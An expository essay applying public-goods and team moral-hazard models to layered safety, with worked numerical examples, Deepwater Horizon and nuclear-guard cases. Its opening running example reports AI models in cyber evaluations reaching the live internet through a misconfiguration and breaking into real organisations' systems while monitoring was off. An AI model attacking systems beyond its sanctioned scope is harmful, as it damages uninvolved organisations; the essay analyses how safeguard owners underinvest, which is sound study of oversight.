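# Weakest-Link Public Goods and Moral Hazard in Teams as Models of Layered Safety

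## When safety depends on several owners: the terms and a running example

Layered safety protects a system with several safeguards, so that the failure of one need not cause an accident. Hospitals, airlines, oil wells and computer networks all rely on it. The safeguards often belong to different people or firms. Each owner decides how much care to take and pays for it, but everyone shares the result. Economists study this arrangement with two families of models. Public goods models describe how separate contributions combine into one level of safety. Models of moral hazard in teams describe people who produce a result together but cannot see how hard each of them worked. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when others cannot observe that care and bear part of the resulting losses.

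AI model testing provided a clear example in 2026. AI developers hire outside firms to measure how well a new model can break into computers. One such firm, Irregular, builds simulated company networks, and the model must break into a machine on the network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs of Anthropic's Claude models. In six of them, Claude had reached the live internet and broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the model in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew.

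Several owners had a safeguard that might have stopped this. Irregular was responsible for the test environment. Anthropic could have watched the runs as they happened, and it had switched off the filters and monitoring that accompany its public models to measure what the model could do without them. The three organisations had their own defences, which Claude got past with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic wrote that it and Irregular could have prevented the break-ins or made them less likely by checking every path to the internet beforehand, monitoring the logs in real time and reading the transcripts more thoroughly.

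Other developers relied on the same tester. OpenAI (2026), in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, reported that a misconfiguration at Irregular had also let its models attack a real website. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, added Google and Meta to the list. Four developers therefore depended on one firm's care, and some of the harm from a lapse fell on organisations that had no part in the tests. When does each owner in such a chain do too little? One owner might relax because it expects somebody else to catch the mistake. Another might take care because a single failure would undo everyone's work. A third might take only as much care as its own losses justify and ignore the losses of others.

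### Public good, effort and stake

A test environment that stays sealed benefits the firm that built it, every developer whose models run in it, and strangers whose websites those models cannot reach. Economists call something like this a public good because one person's benefit leaves no less for anyone else and nobody can shut others out of it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, Bob pays for a streetlight and cannot stop his neighbour Sally from benefiting, so she has little reason to contribute. Economists call it free riding when people do less because others' effort already protects them. Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) treats computer reliability as a public good that programmers and system administrators produce together, each at a private cost.

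Effort means work that makes a safeguard less likely to fail but uses time, money or other resources. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives 48 to 72 hours as the typical turnaround for its tests, so another round of checks takes time from other work. The firm had checked whether the fictional company in one scenario shared its name with a real one, but it missed a little-known web domain, which several models then attacked. Irregular now proposes to repeat such checks before each run, which would take more effort.

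An owner's stake is what it personally loses if the whole system fails, which can differ greatly from the damage done. The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in April 2010, killing eleven men and spilling an estimated 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. BP operated the well, Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton supplied the cement for the well's walls. In 2014 a federal judge put BP's share of the fault at 67%, Transocean's at 30% and Halliburton's at 3%, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *BP grossly negligent in 2010 oil spill, judge says*. He also upheld contracts in which BP had agreed to indemnify the other two. OE Digital's *Court rules BP showed "gross negligence"* reported Halliburton's view that the ruling required BP to cover the compensatory damages claims against Halliburton. Halliburton still had a stake, since it had just agreed to pay $1.1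 billion to settle claims over the spill, but the contracts helped determine how large that stake was.

Each owner chooses the effort that is best for it, given the others' efforts. A Nash equilibrium, or simply an equilibrium, is a set of efforts where no owner can gain by changing only its own. The social optimum is the set of efforts that minimises the total of everyone's accident losses and effort costs. It almost always leaves some risk, because beyond some point another hour of checking costs more than the accidents it prevents. Underinvestment is effort that leaves the system less safe than it would be at the social optimum.

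### Varian's notation and the three combination rules

Varian puts all this into one line. Owner *i* chooses an effort xᵢ, pays cᵢ for each unit of it, and receives a value vᵢ if the system works. A function F, the combination rule, turns the separate efforts into one overall level, and a function P turns that level into the probability that the system works. Owner *i*'s expected payoff is

vᵢ · P(F(x)) − cᵢ · xᵢ

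With two owners, society's payoff is the sum:

(v₁ + v₂) · P(F(x₁, x₂)) − c₁x₁ − c₂x₂

The value vᵢ is the owner's stake, the difference between the outcome when the system works and the outcome when it fails. An owner who gains $100 million if it works therefore has the same stake as one who loses $100 million if it fails. The owner's benefit-cost ratio is vᵢ/cᵢ. Varian assumes that P rises with F at a decreasing rate, so the first hour of checking does more good than the hundredth.

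Effort by owner 1 raises P for both owners, but owner 1 considers only v₁ and so may make too little effort. Varian's social payoff includes only the owners. Losses to bystanders, such as the organisations that Claude broke into, count only if an owner has to pay for them or the analyst adds them to the sum.

Varian describes three forms of F using the example of a city defended by walls. Under total effort (F = x₁ + x₂), a single wall protects the city, and its strength depends on the builders' combined work. Under the weakest link (F = min(x₁, x₂)), the wall varies in height, and its lowest point determines whether the defence holds. Under best shot (F = max(x₁, x₂)), the city has several walls, and only the highest matters. Varian adds that many real systems are mixtures of these forms.

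The idea of varying F, also called the "social composition function", goes back to the economist Jack Hirshleifer. Economists had traditionally treated the amount of a public good as the sum of individual contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, argued that other rules matter in practice. The weakest-link rule tends to arise where each person has a veto over the total, as when each is responsible for one link of a chain. The best-shot rule fits a community that seeks a single prize of overwhelming importance, which anyone's effort might secure. He found that the shortfall in the public good is smaller under the weakest-link rule than under the sum, and larger under the best-shot rule.

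Varian takes the stakes v₁ and v₂ as fixed, whereas in Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) people choose the stakes when they write a contract, as BP and its contractors did. A team produces one output, and the open questions are how its members divide it and what anyone can observe about their work. Border's lecture notes on the paper, also titled *Moral hazard in teams* (2004), define a sharing rule as a schedule that fixes each member's pay for every possible total output, with the payments always adding up to exactly that output. The requirement that payments add up is called a balanced budget, and Holmström's best-known result is that no such rule can sustain the best effort from every member.

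### The running example

This example uses invented round numbers to make the models easier to compare. Each safeguard owner loses $100 million if the system fails, and one unit of effort costs $1 million, so the benefit-cost ratio is 100. A safeguard that gets x units of effort fails with probability e^(−x), where e is about 2.718. With no effort it is certain to fail, and each added unit multiplies its chance of failing by 1/e, or about 0.37.

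The running example starts with one owner and one safeguard, so the system fails whenever the safeguard does. The expected loss is $100 million times the chance of failure, and the owner wants to minimize that loss plus the cost of effort.

| Units of effort | Chance of failure | Expected loss ($m) | Effort cost ($m) | Total ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100.0 | 0 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 36.8% | 36.8 | 1 | 37.8 |
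| 2 | 13.5% | 13.5 | 2 | 15.5 |
| 3 | 5.0% | 5.0 | 3 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 1.8 | 4 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.7 | 5 | 5.7 |
| 6 | 0.2% | 0.2 | 6 | 6.2 |

The first unit costs $1 million and removes $63 million of expected loss. The fifth removes $1.16 million, slightly more than it costs. The sixth would remove only $0.43 million, so the owner does not buy it.

If the owner can buy fractions of a unit, it does best by stopping where the next sliver of effort saves exactly what it costs. In millions of dollars, the total is

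100 · e^(−x) + x

As x grows, the first term falls at the rate 100 · e^(−x) and the second rises at the rate 1. The two rates balance when

100 · e^(−x) = 1, so e^(−x) = 1/100 and x = ln 100 ≈ 4.6

The owner buys 4.6 units of effort, which leaves a 1% chance of failure. The effort costs $4.6 million and the expected loss is $1 million, for a total of $5.6 million. This choice satisfies Varian's condition for a single owner, v · P′(x) = c, with v = 100, c = 1 and P(x) = 1 − e^(−x).

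By the same algebra, an owner with any stake in the example stops adding effort when the chance of failure falls to c/v, the inverse of its benefit-cost ratio. An owner with $50 million at stake stops at 2%, and one with $200 million stops at 0.5%. Doubling the stake halves the risk but adds only about 0.7 units of effort, or $0.7 million. A small saving on care can therefore come with a large increase in risk.

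A chance of 1% is also the social optimum here, because the owner bears the whole loss. If an accident also cost a bystander $100 million that the owner never had to pay, the owner would still stop at 1%. The total loss would be $200 million, however, so the social optimum would be 0.5%. This gap is the simplest form of underinvestment, and it arises with only one safeguard.

With a second owner, the system's chance of failure becomes e^(−F), where F is the owners' combined effort and depends on the combination rule. If one owner puts in 2 units and the other 4, the system fails with a probability of 13.5% under the weakest link, 1.8% under best shot, and 0.25% under total effort, which adds the units to get 6. The total-effort figure is the product of the other two, so in this example total effort describes two independent safeguards that must both fail before an accident happens. These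 figures hold the two efforts fixed. In an equilibrium each owner would adjust to the other, for reasons that differ from rule to rule.

The example is much simplified. It assumes that the owner treats an uncertain loss as equal to its average, which a large firm might do and a small one might not. It also assumes that every unit of effort cuts the risk by the same proportion, whereas Irregular's check on the fictional name took effort and, that time, did not reduce the risk.

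### Why effort is hard to see

The owner in the example knows its own x, but other people usually do not, partly because accidents are rare. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Irregular put the rate at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, and said the incidents usually came late, after hundreds of turns. Its logs were also full of attacks the models were supposed to make, which hid the few they were not supposed to make. The earliest incidents Anthropic found dated from April, but it did not find them until late July. Neither of the two victims it managed to reach had noticed anything.

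In the running example, an outsider who sees twenty years without an accident learns only a little about whether the owner was careful. Suppose the 1% is the chance of failure in a given year, and that quietly dropping one unit of effort raises it to 2.7%. A careful owner then has an 82% chance of no accident over twenty years, and an owner who dropped the unit has a 58% chance.

When an accident happens, many people have contributed to it. The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster blamed "several individual missteps and oversights" by BP, Halliburton and Transocean, as the Oil & Gas Journal's *Panel* reported, and a court took more than four years to assign percentages of fault. The parties to the AI tests have also described their failure in somewhat different ways. In July Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding between itself and its partner.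 A month later Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) placed the misconfiguration inside a third-party environment. Both descriptions may be accurate, but they give a reader different ideas of who should have done more. Woodward, an expert whom The Record interviewed, said of Irregular's own account that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," and objected that it gave no dates and named nobody responsible for the fixes.

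Holmström's model assumes an extreme form of this difficulty. As Border states the problem, team members can observe only total output, not one another's effort, so pay can depend only on output. Real owners can often do somewhat better by inspecting each other's work, though this takes resources. After the incidents, OpenAI said that it would review how it agrees with outside testers on scope, isolation, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test. Terms like these would let a developer check part of a tester's effort before anything goes wrong.

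## The view that a weakest link keeps every owner working

If nobody can see how careful an owner is, the owner needs a reason of its own to take care. Jack Hirshleifer thought a weakest link provides one. His example was Anarchia, an imaginary low-lying island where each citizen builds a dyke along his own stretch of coast. When the sea rises, it comes in over the lowest dyke and floods everyone. Brooks explains in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* that a citizen on the island who builds nothing and relies on his neighbour's dyke gets no protection.

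Sally could enjoy Bob's streetlight without paying for it, but on Anarchia no citizen can make up for a neighbour's low dyke, so nobody gains by leaving the work to others. Hirshleifer therefore expected a smaller shortfall under this rule than when efforts add up. He also used the rule to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing his duty. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) predicts more generally that free riding should be least under the weakest link and greatest under best shot.

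### How owners respond to one another

Suppose that two owners in the running example share a weakest-link system, and the first has put in 3 units of effort. If the second puts in 2 units, the system has a 13.5% chance of failing, and the second owner's expected loss and effort total $15.5 million. With 3 units, the chance of failure falls to 5% and the total to $8 million. A fourth unit would cost another $1 million without reducing the chance of failure, because the first owner's safeguard would then be the weaker one. The second owner therefore does best by also putting in 3 units.

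The second owner would not match the first at every level. If the first put in 6 units, the second would stop at 4.6, the amount it would choose if it were alone.

Varian writes this behaviour as a reaction function, which gives an owner's best effort for each effort the other might make. Let x̄₁ be the effort that owner 1 would choose alone, where v₁ · P′(x̄₁) = c₁. As long as owner 1's effort is the smaller one, its payoff is v₁ · P(x₁) − c₁x₁, which rises until x₁ reaches x̄₁. Once x₁ exceeds x₂, the payoff is v₁ · P(x₂) − c₁x₁, which only falls as x₁ grows. So owner 1 chooses

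f₁(x₂) = min(x₂, x̄₁)

and owner 2 chooses f₂(x₁) = min(x₁, x̄₂). The two choices are consistent whenever both owners make the same effort and neither exceeds the level it would choose alone. Every common effort from zero up to the smaller of x̄₁ and x̄₂ is therefore an equilibrium.

In the running example, this range is from 0 to 4.6 units. Two units each is an equilibrium, and so is zero effort, although the system is then certain to fail. Both owners prefer the higher equilibria, since each bears a total cost of $100 million at zero effort, $15.5 million at 2 units and $5.6 million at 4.6. Economists say the highest equilibrium Pareto dominates the others, meaning that it leaves nobody worse off and at least one person better off. When owners settle on a low equilibrium although they would all prefer a higher one, economists call it a coordination failure.

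### Why the best equilibrium can be the best outcome for everyone

At the social optimum of a weakest-link system, all owners make the same effort, because anything above the minimum is wasted. With two owners, the best common effort x satisfies

(v₁ + v₂) · P′(x) = c₁ + c₂

If the owners are identical, this becomes 2v · P′(x) = 2c. The twos cancel, leaving v · P′(x) = c, the condition for a single owner acting alone. With n identical owners, n cancels in the same way. Varian concludes that the best equilibrium and the social optimum have the same reliability however many identical owners there are.

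An owner choosing its effort ignores the benefit to the others, which usually causes underinvestment. Under a weakest link, though, the others benefit only if they also raise their own efforts, which adds to their costs. The ratio of extra benefit to extra cost is the same for them as for the first owner, so the effort that is best for that owner is also best for the group. In the running example, ten owners would each choose 4.6 units, and the system would fail with a probability of 1%. A planner minimising their combined costs would choose the same effort levels.

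Hirshleifer claims that owners come close to the best level for their kind of system, but that level may still leave more risk than a different design would. Varian shows that the socially optimal chance of success is always lower under the weakest link than under total effort, because every owner has to pay for each improvement. In the running example, two owners together spend $9.2 million to reduce the risk to 1%. Under total effort, $5.3 million would reduce it to 0.5%, the social optimum for that rule.

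### The O-ring argument

Economists who study firms make a related argument. In 1993 Michael Kremer described production in which one faulty part can ruin the whole product, and named his theory after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Rauh's *The O-ring theory of the firm* extends the idea to workers who may shirk. His model covers products that need every part, as a car needs both a steering column and a headlight assembly. Total output equals the smallest output of any task, so a worker who shirks brings total output to zero.

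Rauh argues that nobody can free ride in a weakest-link team, because the others cannot cover for a worker who shirks. A manager who can inspect each worker's output will find the shirker, and one who sees only the finished product will punish the whole team, including the shirker.

Safeguard owners can hide low effort more easily than this, because a weak safeguard does not fail every time. In the running example, an owner that cuts its effort from 4.6 units to 3.6 raises the chance of failure from 1% to 2.7%, so an accident remains unlikely. The owner still has a reason not to make the cut, because it would save $1 million on effort but add $1.7 million to its own expected loss. If somebody else bore most of that loss, the owner would gain by cutting its effort.

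Rauh also allows for bad luck, so a diligent worker may still produce a faulty part. If the manager can judge only the team's output, effort earns a reward only when everyone's part turns out well. The reward must be worth at least the cost of effort divided by the probability that the whole team succeeds. In one of Rauh's examples, this probability is inversely proportional to the number of workers, so doubling the team doubles the minimum reward each worker needs. Under the O-ring argument, every member still has a reason to work, but members of a large team need a larger reward.

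### Owners with unequal stakes or costs

The result that owners reach the social optimum by themselves depends on their being alike. Suppose that one owner in the running example stands to lose $100 million and the other $50 million. Alone, the first would reduce the risk to 1% and the second to 2%. Under a weakest link, both stop at 2%, because the first owner gains nothing by going further than the second. As Varian puts it, the owner with the lowest benefit-cost ratio determines the system's reliability.

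The social optimum now lies between the two owners' preferred levels. Together they lose $150 million in an accident, and each further unit of common effort costs them $2 million, so they should stop when the risk falls to 2/150, or about 1.3%. Hirshleifer got the diagram of this case wrong in his 1983 article and published a correction in 1985. In the corrected diagram, the owners' reaction curves run together along the line of equal efforts up to the equilibrium, where the less willing owner stops. Between that level and the one the other owner prefers, any change in common effort helps one owner at the other's expense.

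In the example, moving from the equilibrium to the optimum would raise each owner's effort from 3.9 units to 4.3 and cut the risk by a third. The owner with more at stake would gain only about $0.26 million and the other would lose about $0.07 million, so a payment between them could leave both better off. Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology*, reach a similar conclusion about agreements between governments or other parties. They find that coordinating policies is unnecessary when the parties are identical but needed when they are unequal. Agreements between unequal parties fail without transfers of money, but a suitable transfer scheme can turn their differences into an advantage.

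Larger differences between owners widen the gap between the equilibrium and the social optimum. Varian considers owners who have the same stake but different costs of effort. The social optimum depends on their average cost, but the equilibrium depends on the highest. Suppose nine owners in the running example pay $1 million per unit of effort and the tenth pays $10 million. The tenth owner stops when the risk falls to 10%, and the other nine stop too. The average cost is $1.9 million, so the social optimum is a risk of 1.9%.

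Varian infers that weakest-link systems become less reliable as the number of owners grows. Adding identical owners does no harm, but a new owner may have a higher cost than any existing one, and adding more owners cannot offset the effect of the highest cost. How much reliability falls depends on how far that cost exceeds the others. If costs never exceeded $1.5 million, the risk in the example could not rise above 1.5% in the best equilibrium, however many owners joined.

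In the extreme case, one owner can bring everyone's effort to zero. Brooks describes a citizen of Anarchia who values protection so little that he will not pay for even the lowest dyke. His neighbour then gives up too, since the sea would come in from the undefended side. In the running example, this happens when an owner stands to lose less than $1 million, the cost of its first unit of effort. A contract that shifts nearly all of one firm's accident losses to another could have this effect in the model, even if the firm taking on the losses cared a great deal about safety.

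Brooks doubts that Anarchia is a weakest-link case, because a citizen who distrusts his neighbour can build a dyke around his own land. Suppose two citizens each own half of a square island. The coast of each half is as long as two sides of the island, and the inland boundary is as long as one side. Enclosing his whole half therefore costs a citizen 50% more per unit of height than protecting only its coast, but his protection no longer depends on his neighbour. The neighbour may also benefit, because he can use the inland dyke as part of his own. If the two cooperated, they would not need the inland dyke.

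Hirshleifer's result therefore requires both a shared danger and owners who cannot protect themselves separately at a reasonable price. Where they can, a careless owner no longer endangers the others, but the group may spend more than it needs to.

### Doubt about the others

Even identical owners may fall short of the best equilibrium if they are unsure what the others will do. Brooks reproduces a simple game in which two players each decide whether to contribute, at a cost of 1, and each receives 2 if both do. Contributing is worthwhile only if the other player is more than 50% likely to contribute. The game has three equilibria, in which both players contribute, neither does, or each contributes half the time.

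The stakes in the running example are much higher relative to the cost, so it takes more doubt to stop an owner. Suppose that the other owners are either careful or make no effort at all, and let q be the probability that they are all careful. If one of them makes no effort, the system fails whatever this owner does. Its own effort matters only with probability q, so it stops where

100 · e^(−x) = 1/q

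Doubt effectively raises the price of effort from $1 million a unit to $1 million divided by q. An owner that estimates q at one half aims for a risk of 2% instead of 1%, and gives up entirely only when q falls to 1%.

A large group makes the doubt worse. The figures below are for a case in which each of the other owners has an independent 90% chance of being careful.

| Number of owners | Chance that all the others are careful | Effort worth making (units) | Chance of failure if all are careful |
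|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 4.5 | 1.1% |
| 5 | 66% | 4.2 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 39% | 3.7 | 2.6% |
| 20 | 14% | 2.6 | 7.4% |

Most of the danger in the larger groups comes from the careless owners, but doubt about them also makes the careful ones cut back. In *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game*, Cartwright, Gillet and van Vugt (2013) describe the same problem in groups generally and call it strategic uncertainty. They argue that each additional player should make the others less optimistic about the lowest choice.

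Owners can doubt one another without suspecting anyone of carelessness. Barbieri and Malueg (2011), in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information and the "Weakest Link"*, study people who know their own costs of effort but not those of others. In one of their examples, two countries try to keep weapons from a common enemy, who will look for the less guarded source. Each country has private information about the threat and about other uses for its resources.

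In their model, each person draws a cost c from the same distribution and then decides how much to contribute. People with higher costs contribute less, so a person's contribution can set the overall level only if nobody else has a higher cost. Let H(c) be the probability of that, and let v(g) be the value of an overall level g. In the best equilibrium, and as long as c/H(c) rises with c, each person contributes up to the point where

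v′(g) = c / H(c)

People who knew that nobody else had a higher cost would contribute until v′(g) = c. Since H(c) is less than 1 for everyone except a person with the highest possible cost, almost everyone contributes less than that. As in the table, a probability divides the cost, but here every player behaves sensibly.

In one of Barbieri and Malueg's examples, the level of the good lies between 0 and 1, and costs follow a particular distribution between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.2. Two people provide an average level of 0.60 in the best equilibrium, compared with 0.67 if they knew each other's costs. With four people, the figures are 0.20 and 0.50, so not knowing each other's costs lowers the level much more in the larger group. Nobody contributing is also an equilibrium, whatever the costs.

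When one owner in a pair becomes likely to face higher costs, both contribute less, because the other expects more of his own effort to be wasted. Uncertainty about how much effort the task requires can do similar harm. In *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) found in the laboratory that this uncertainty was particularly damaging under a weakest link, where nobody can compensate for one person's low contribution.

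Talking can help, but only if people can be specific about their costs. Barbieri and Malueg show that people who tell each other their exact costs can reach the same outcome as if those costs had been public from the start. They gain nothing by lying, because someone who exaggerates his cost may reduce the others' contributions below the level he wants, and someone who understates it may lead them to contribute more than he wants to match. When people can say only whether their costs come from a favourable or an unfavourable distribution, everyone wants to claim the favourable one so that the others will contribute more, and nobody can believe the message. Firms that keep their costs secret for commercial reasons, or governments that must protect their sources, may be limited to such vague messages.

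### Whether owners will find the best equilibrium

Defenders of the weakest-link view accept that there are many equilibria, but they think the best one is a natural focal point, an outcome people converge on because it stands out. Varian argues that it is "natural to think of it as the likely outcome," since every owner prefers it to the others. He adds that Hirshleifer supported this choice by noting that owners who act in turn and can see earlier choices have no reason to settle for less. A court can also provide a focal point by announcing a standard of due care.

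The argument is strongest for two similar owners with high stakes who know each other well, because each can work out the best common level and expect the other to do the same. The argument assumes that every owner knows enough about the others' stakes and costs to identify that level, and trusts them to aim for it. It also assumes that every owner expects the others to have this trust, because an owner that expects its partner to hesitate has a reason to hesitate too.

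A shared preference does not create this trust. If one owner puts in 4.6 units and another puts in none, the first pays $4.6 million and still loses $100 million in the accident, while the second loses only the $100 million. High effort gives the best result but leaves an owner worse off if another falls short. Cartwright and colleagues use this risk to explain why laboratory pairs usually reach high effort and larger groups often fall to the minimum.

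## The view that backup layers let each owner slack

A citizen of Anarchia has to build his own dyke because nobody else's can replace it. In layered safety, however, the layers are often supposed to cover for each other. A second reviewer may catch what the first missed, and an accident happens only if every layer fails. An owner with a backup can therefore do less and still be fairly safe. Hirshleifer expected such systems to suffer most from free riding, and later writers argued that an extra layer may leave a system no safer, or even make it more dangerous.

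### One owner works and the others free ride

The total-effort rule applies when safeguards fail independently and an accident happens only if all of them fail, because multiplying their chances of failure adds up the efforts:

e^(−x₁) · e^(−x₂) = e^(−(x₁ + x₂))

An owner with $100 million at stake wants 4.6 units in total and does not care who supplies them. If the other owner puts in 3 units, it adds 1.6. If the other puts in 4.6 or more, it does nothing. Varian writes this reaction function as

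f₁(x₂) = x̄₁ − x₂

with zero as the lowest possible effort.

Now suppose that the second owner has only $50 million at stake, so it wants just 3.9 units in total. If it starts with 2 units, the first owner adds 2.6 to reach 4.6. That total is more than the second owner wants, so it cuts back to 1.3 units, and the first owner raises its effort to 3.3. The adjustments end when the first owner supplies all 4.6 units and the second supplies none. Varian concludes that the owner with the highest benefit-cost ratio determines the system's reliability and that all the others free ride on it. The owners can share the work only when their ratios are equal, and then any split that adds up to 4.6 is an equilibrium. Under a weakest link, the owner with the lowest ratio determines the system's reliability.

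Adding identical owners does not change their total effort, X. Each owner stops adding effort when 100 · e^(−X) = 1, however many owners there are. But the socially optimal total rises with the number of owners, because each new owner brings another $100 million that an accident would destroy. With n owners, the optimum satisfies n · 100 · e^(−X) = 1.

| Owners | Total effort in equilibrium | Chance of failure | Total effort at the optimum | Chance of failure | Extra cost of the equilibrium ($m) |
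|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 1% | 4.6 | 1% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 1% | 5.3 | 0.5% | 0.3 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 1% | 6.2 | 0.2% | 2.4 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 1% | 6.9 | 0.1% | 6.7 |

If five owners share the work equally, each puts in 0.92 units, and each safeguard fails 40% of the time. Together, the five layers are exactly as safe as one careful owner working alone. An outsider who counted the layers would think the system much safer than it is.

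A newcomer lowers the risk only if it has a higher benefit-cost ratio than every existing owner. An owner who could buy effort at $0.5 million a unit, with the usual $100 million at stake, would supply all the effort and reduce the risk to 0.5%. A newcomer with high costs would contribute nothing and leave the risk unchanged. Varian therefore expects a system that depends on total effort to become more reliable as owners with varying costs join it.

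The equilibrium can also give the work to the wrong owner. Suppose one owner loses $100 million in an accident and pays $1 million per unit of effort, while another loses $300 million and pays $2 million. The second owner has the higher ratio of loss to cost, 150 against 100, so it does all the work. It buys 5 units for $10 million and leaves a risk of 0.67%. At the social optimum, the first owner would do all the work because its effort is cheaper, buying 6 units for $6 million and reducing the risk to 0.25%.

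Best shot and total effort have the same social optimum, because one owner should do all the work under either rule. Varian treats the two as equivalent, but their equilibria can differ. Under best shot, an owner cannot add to another owner's effort and has to exceed it alone. Suppose an owner with $50 million at stake already puts in 3.9 units of effort, leaving a 2% risk. An owner with $100 million at stake then expects to lose $2 million. Taking over would cost it $4.6 million in effort and still leave an expected loss of $1 million, so it stays idle and the risk remains at 2%. It would take over only if the other owner had less than about $18 million at stake. A backup that completely replaces the first safeguard can therefore leave the job with the owner who has less at stake.

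### When everyone waits for a volunteer

These equilibria assume that the owners somehow know which of them will do the work. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) studies the case where they do not. Any member of a group can provide a collective good alone, at a personal cost, and everyone loses if nobody does. Diekmann connects this failure to act with what the psychologists Darley and Latané called diffusion of responsibility, in which each bystander to an emergency leaves it to the others to help.

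Suppose that a thorough check costs $5 million and rules out the accident, and that each owner loses $100 million if nobody runs it. An owner alone always runs the check. With several owners there is one equilibrium for each of them, in which that owner checks and the rest do not. If they cannot agree on who it should be, they may all behave alike and skip the check with some probability q. An owner is willing to leave this to chance only if checking and skipping cost it the same on average. With c for the cost of the check, a for the loss and n for the number of owners, this means

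c = a · q^(n−1), so q = (c/a)^(1/(n−1))

The chance that nobody checks is qⁿ, or (c/a)^(n/(n−1)).

| Owners | Chance that each skips the check | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 5 | 47% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 72% | 3.6% |

In equilibrium, the chance that nobody checks rises with the size of the group, as *Let George Do It* notes, and approaches 5%, the ratio of the cost to the loss. Each extra owner therefore adds to the danger, whereas under total effort extra owners had no effect. *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* finds that the problem persists even when group members are closely related and so have some interest in one another's welfare.

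The owners' uncertainty is also expensive. Since checking and skipping are equally good, each owner expects to lose $5 million, the same as if it had run the check itself. Together the five owners expect to lose $25 million, although one $5 million check would have protected them all. Naming who must check would remove the problem, so the dilemma applies best to groups whose members cannot see what the others have done and have not agreed who does what.

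### Cheng's guards

Real reviewers seldom choose between a perfect check and no check at all. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, models people who choose how carefully to look. A team of n guards watches a system for errors, each working independently. If an error occurs and nobody finds it, the system crashes and every guard is punished. Guard *i* minimises

a₀ · m₁m₂…mₙ · B + c(mᵢ)

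Here a₀ is the chance that an error occurs, mᵢ is the guard's chance of overlooking an error (the miss rate), B is the punishment, and c(mᵢ) is the effort cost of keeping the miss rate that low. A guard who makes no effort misses every error and has an effort cost of zero. This cost rises more and more steeply as the miss rate falls, and Cheng assumes that it is infinite at a miss rate of zero.

A guard who lowers his miss rate slightly reduces the expected punishment but pays more for his effort. He stops where the two balance. If all guards are alike, this gives

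a₀ · m^(n−1) · B = −c′(m)

The left side is the value to a guard of taking a little more care. Adding another guard multiplies this value by m, which is less than 1 because the new guard will find some of the errors that he misses. Every guard therefore takes less care. Cheng calls this the free-rider effect.

Whether the system as a whole becomes safer depends on how far the guards relax. Multiplying both sides by m and dividing by B gives the chance of a crash:

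a₀ · mⁿ = −m · c′(m) / B

Adding a guard raises m, so the crash becomes less likely only if −m · c′(m) falls as m rises. Differentiating gives the condition

m · c″(m) / (−c′(m)) > 1

The left side is an elasticity, the percentage by which the marginal cost of care falls when the miss rate rises by 1%. If this cost falls quickly, a guard relaxes only slightly before the rest of his effort is worth keeping up, and the extra guard more than makes up for his slackness. If it falls slowly, he relaxes much more.

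In the running example, one unit of care divides the miss rate by e, so −m · c′(m) is the cost of the next unit. Cheng's condition requires each unit to cost more than the one before. In that example every unit costs the same, so the elasticity is exactly 1 and an extra guard makes no difference, as Varian found for identical owners.

Two cost functions show how much can depend on this. In both, an error that nobody looks for would cost each guard $100 million on average. The first is c = k(1/m − 1) with k equal to $1 million, so k/(a₀B) is 0.01. Each unit of care costs more than the last, as it might for a guard who tires, and equilibrium requires m^(n+1) = 0.01. The second is c = 2k(1 − √m) with k equal to $10 million, so k/(a₀B) is 0.1. Each unit costs less than the last, as it might for a reviewer who must spend days learning a system before finding anything but can then check it quickly.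 Equilibrium requires m^(n−½) = 0.1.

| Guards | Rising unit cost: each guard's miss rate | An error gets past all | Falling unit cost: each guard's miss rate | An error gets past all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 21.5% | 4.6% | 21.5% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 31.6% | 3.2% | 39.8% | 6.3% |

With rising unit costs, extra guards help, but much less than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. If each guard still missed 10% of errors, two would let through 1% and three only 0.1%. But each guard misses more when others are added, and no number of guards can bring the share of errors let through below 1%. With falling unit costs, every added guard increases that share, and three guards let through six times as many errors as one.

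The second function sets the cost of perfect vigilance at $20 million, whereas Cheng assumes it is infinite. The table would be the same, though, if the cost rose without limit only at miss rates far below 1%.

### Sagan's warning about nuclear guards

Cheng built his model to support an argument about nuclear security. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the United States Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Scott Sagan (2004) warned that this could backfire because a larger force is more likely to include somebody working for the terrorists, managers who feel safer may take on riskier activities, and guards may leave the job to one another. Sagan called the last of these social shirking.

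Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, discusses NASA's Genesis capsule, which crashed, apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in reviews of the spacecraft, and Norman suspects that nobody found the fault partly because so many people were checking. The crash also fits simpler explanations, that all the reviewers relied on the same documents or that none of them had the job of looking at the switches.

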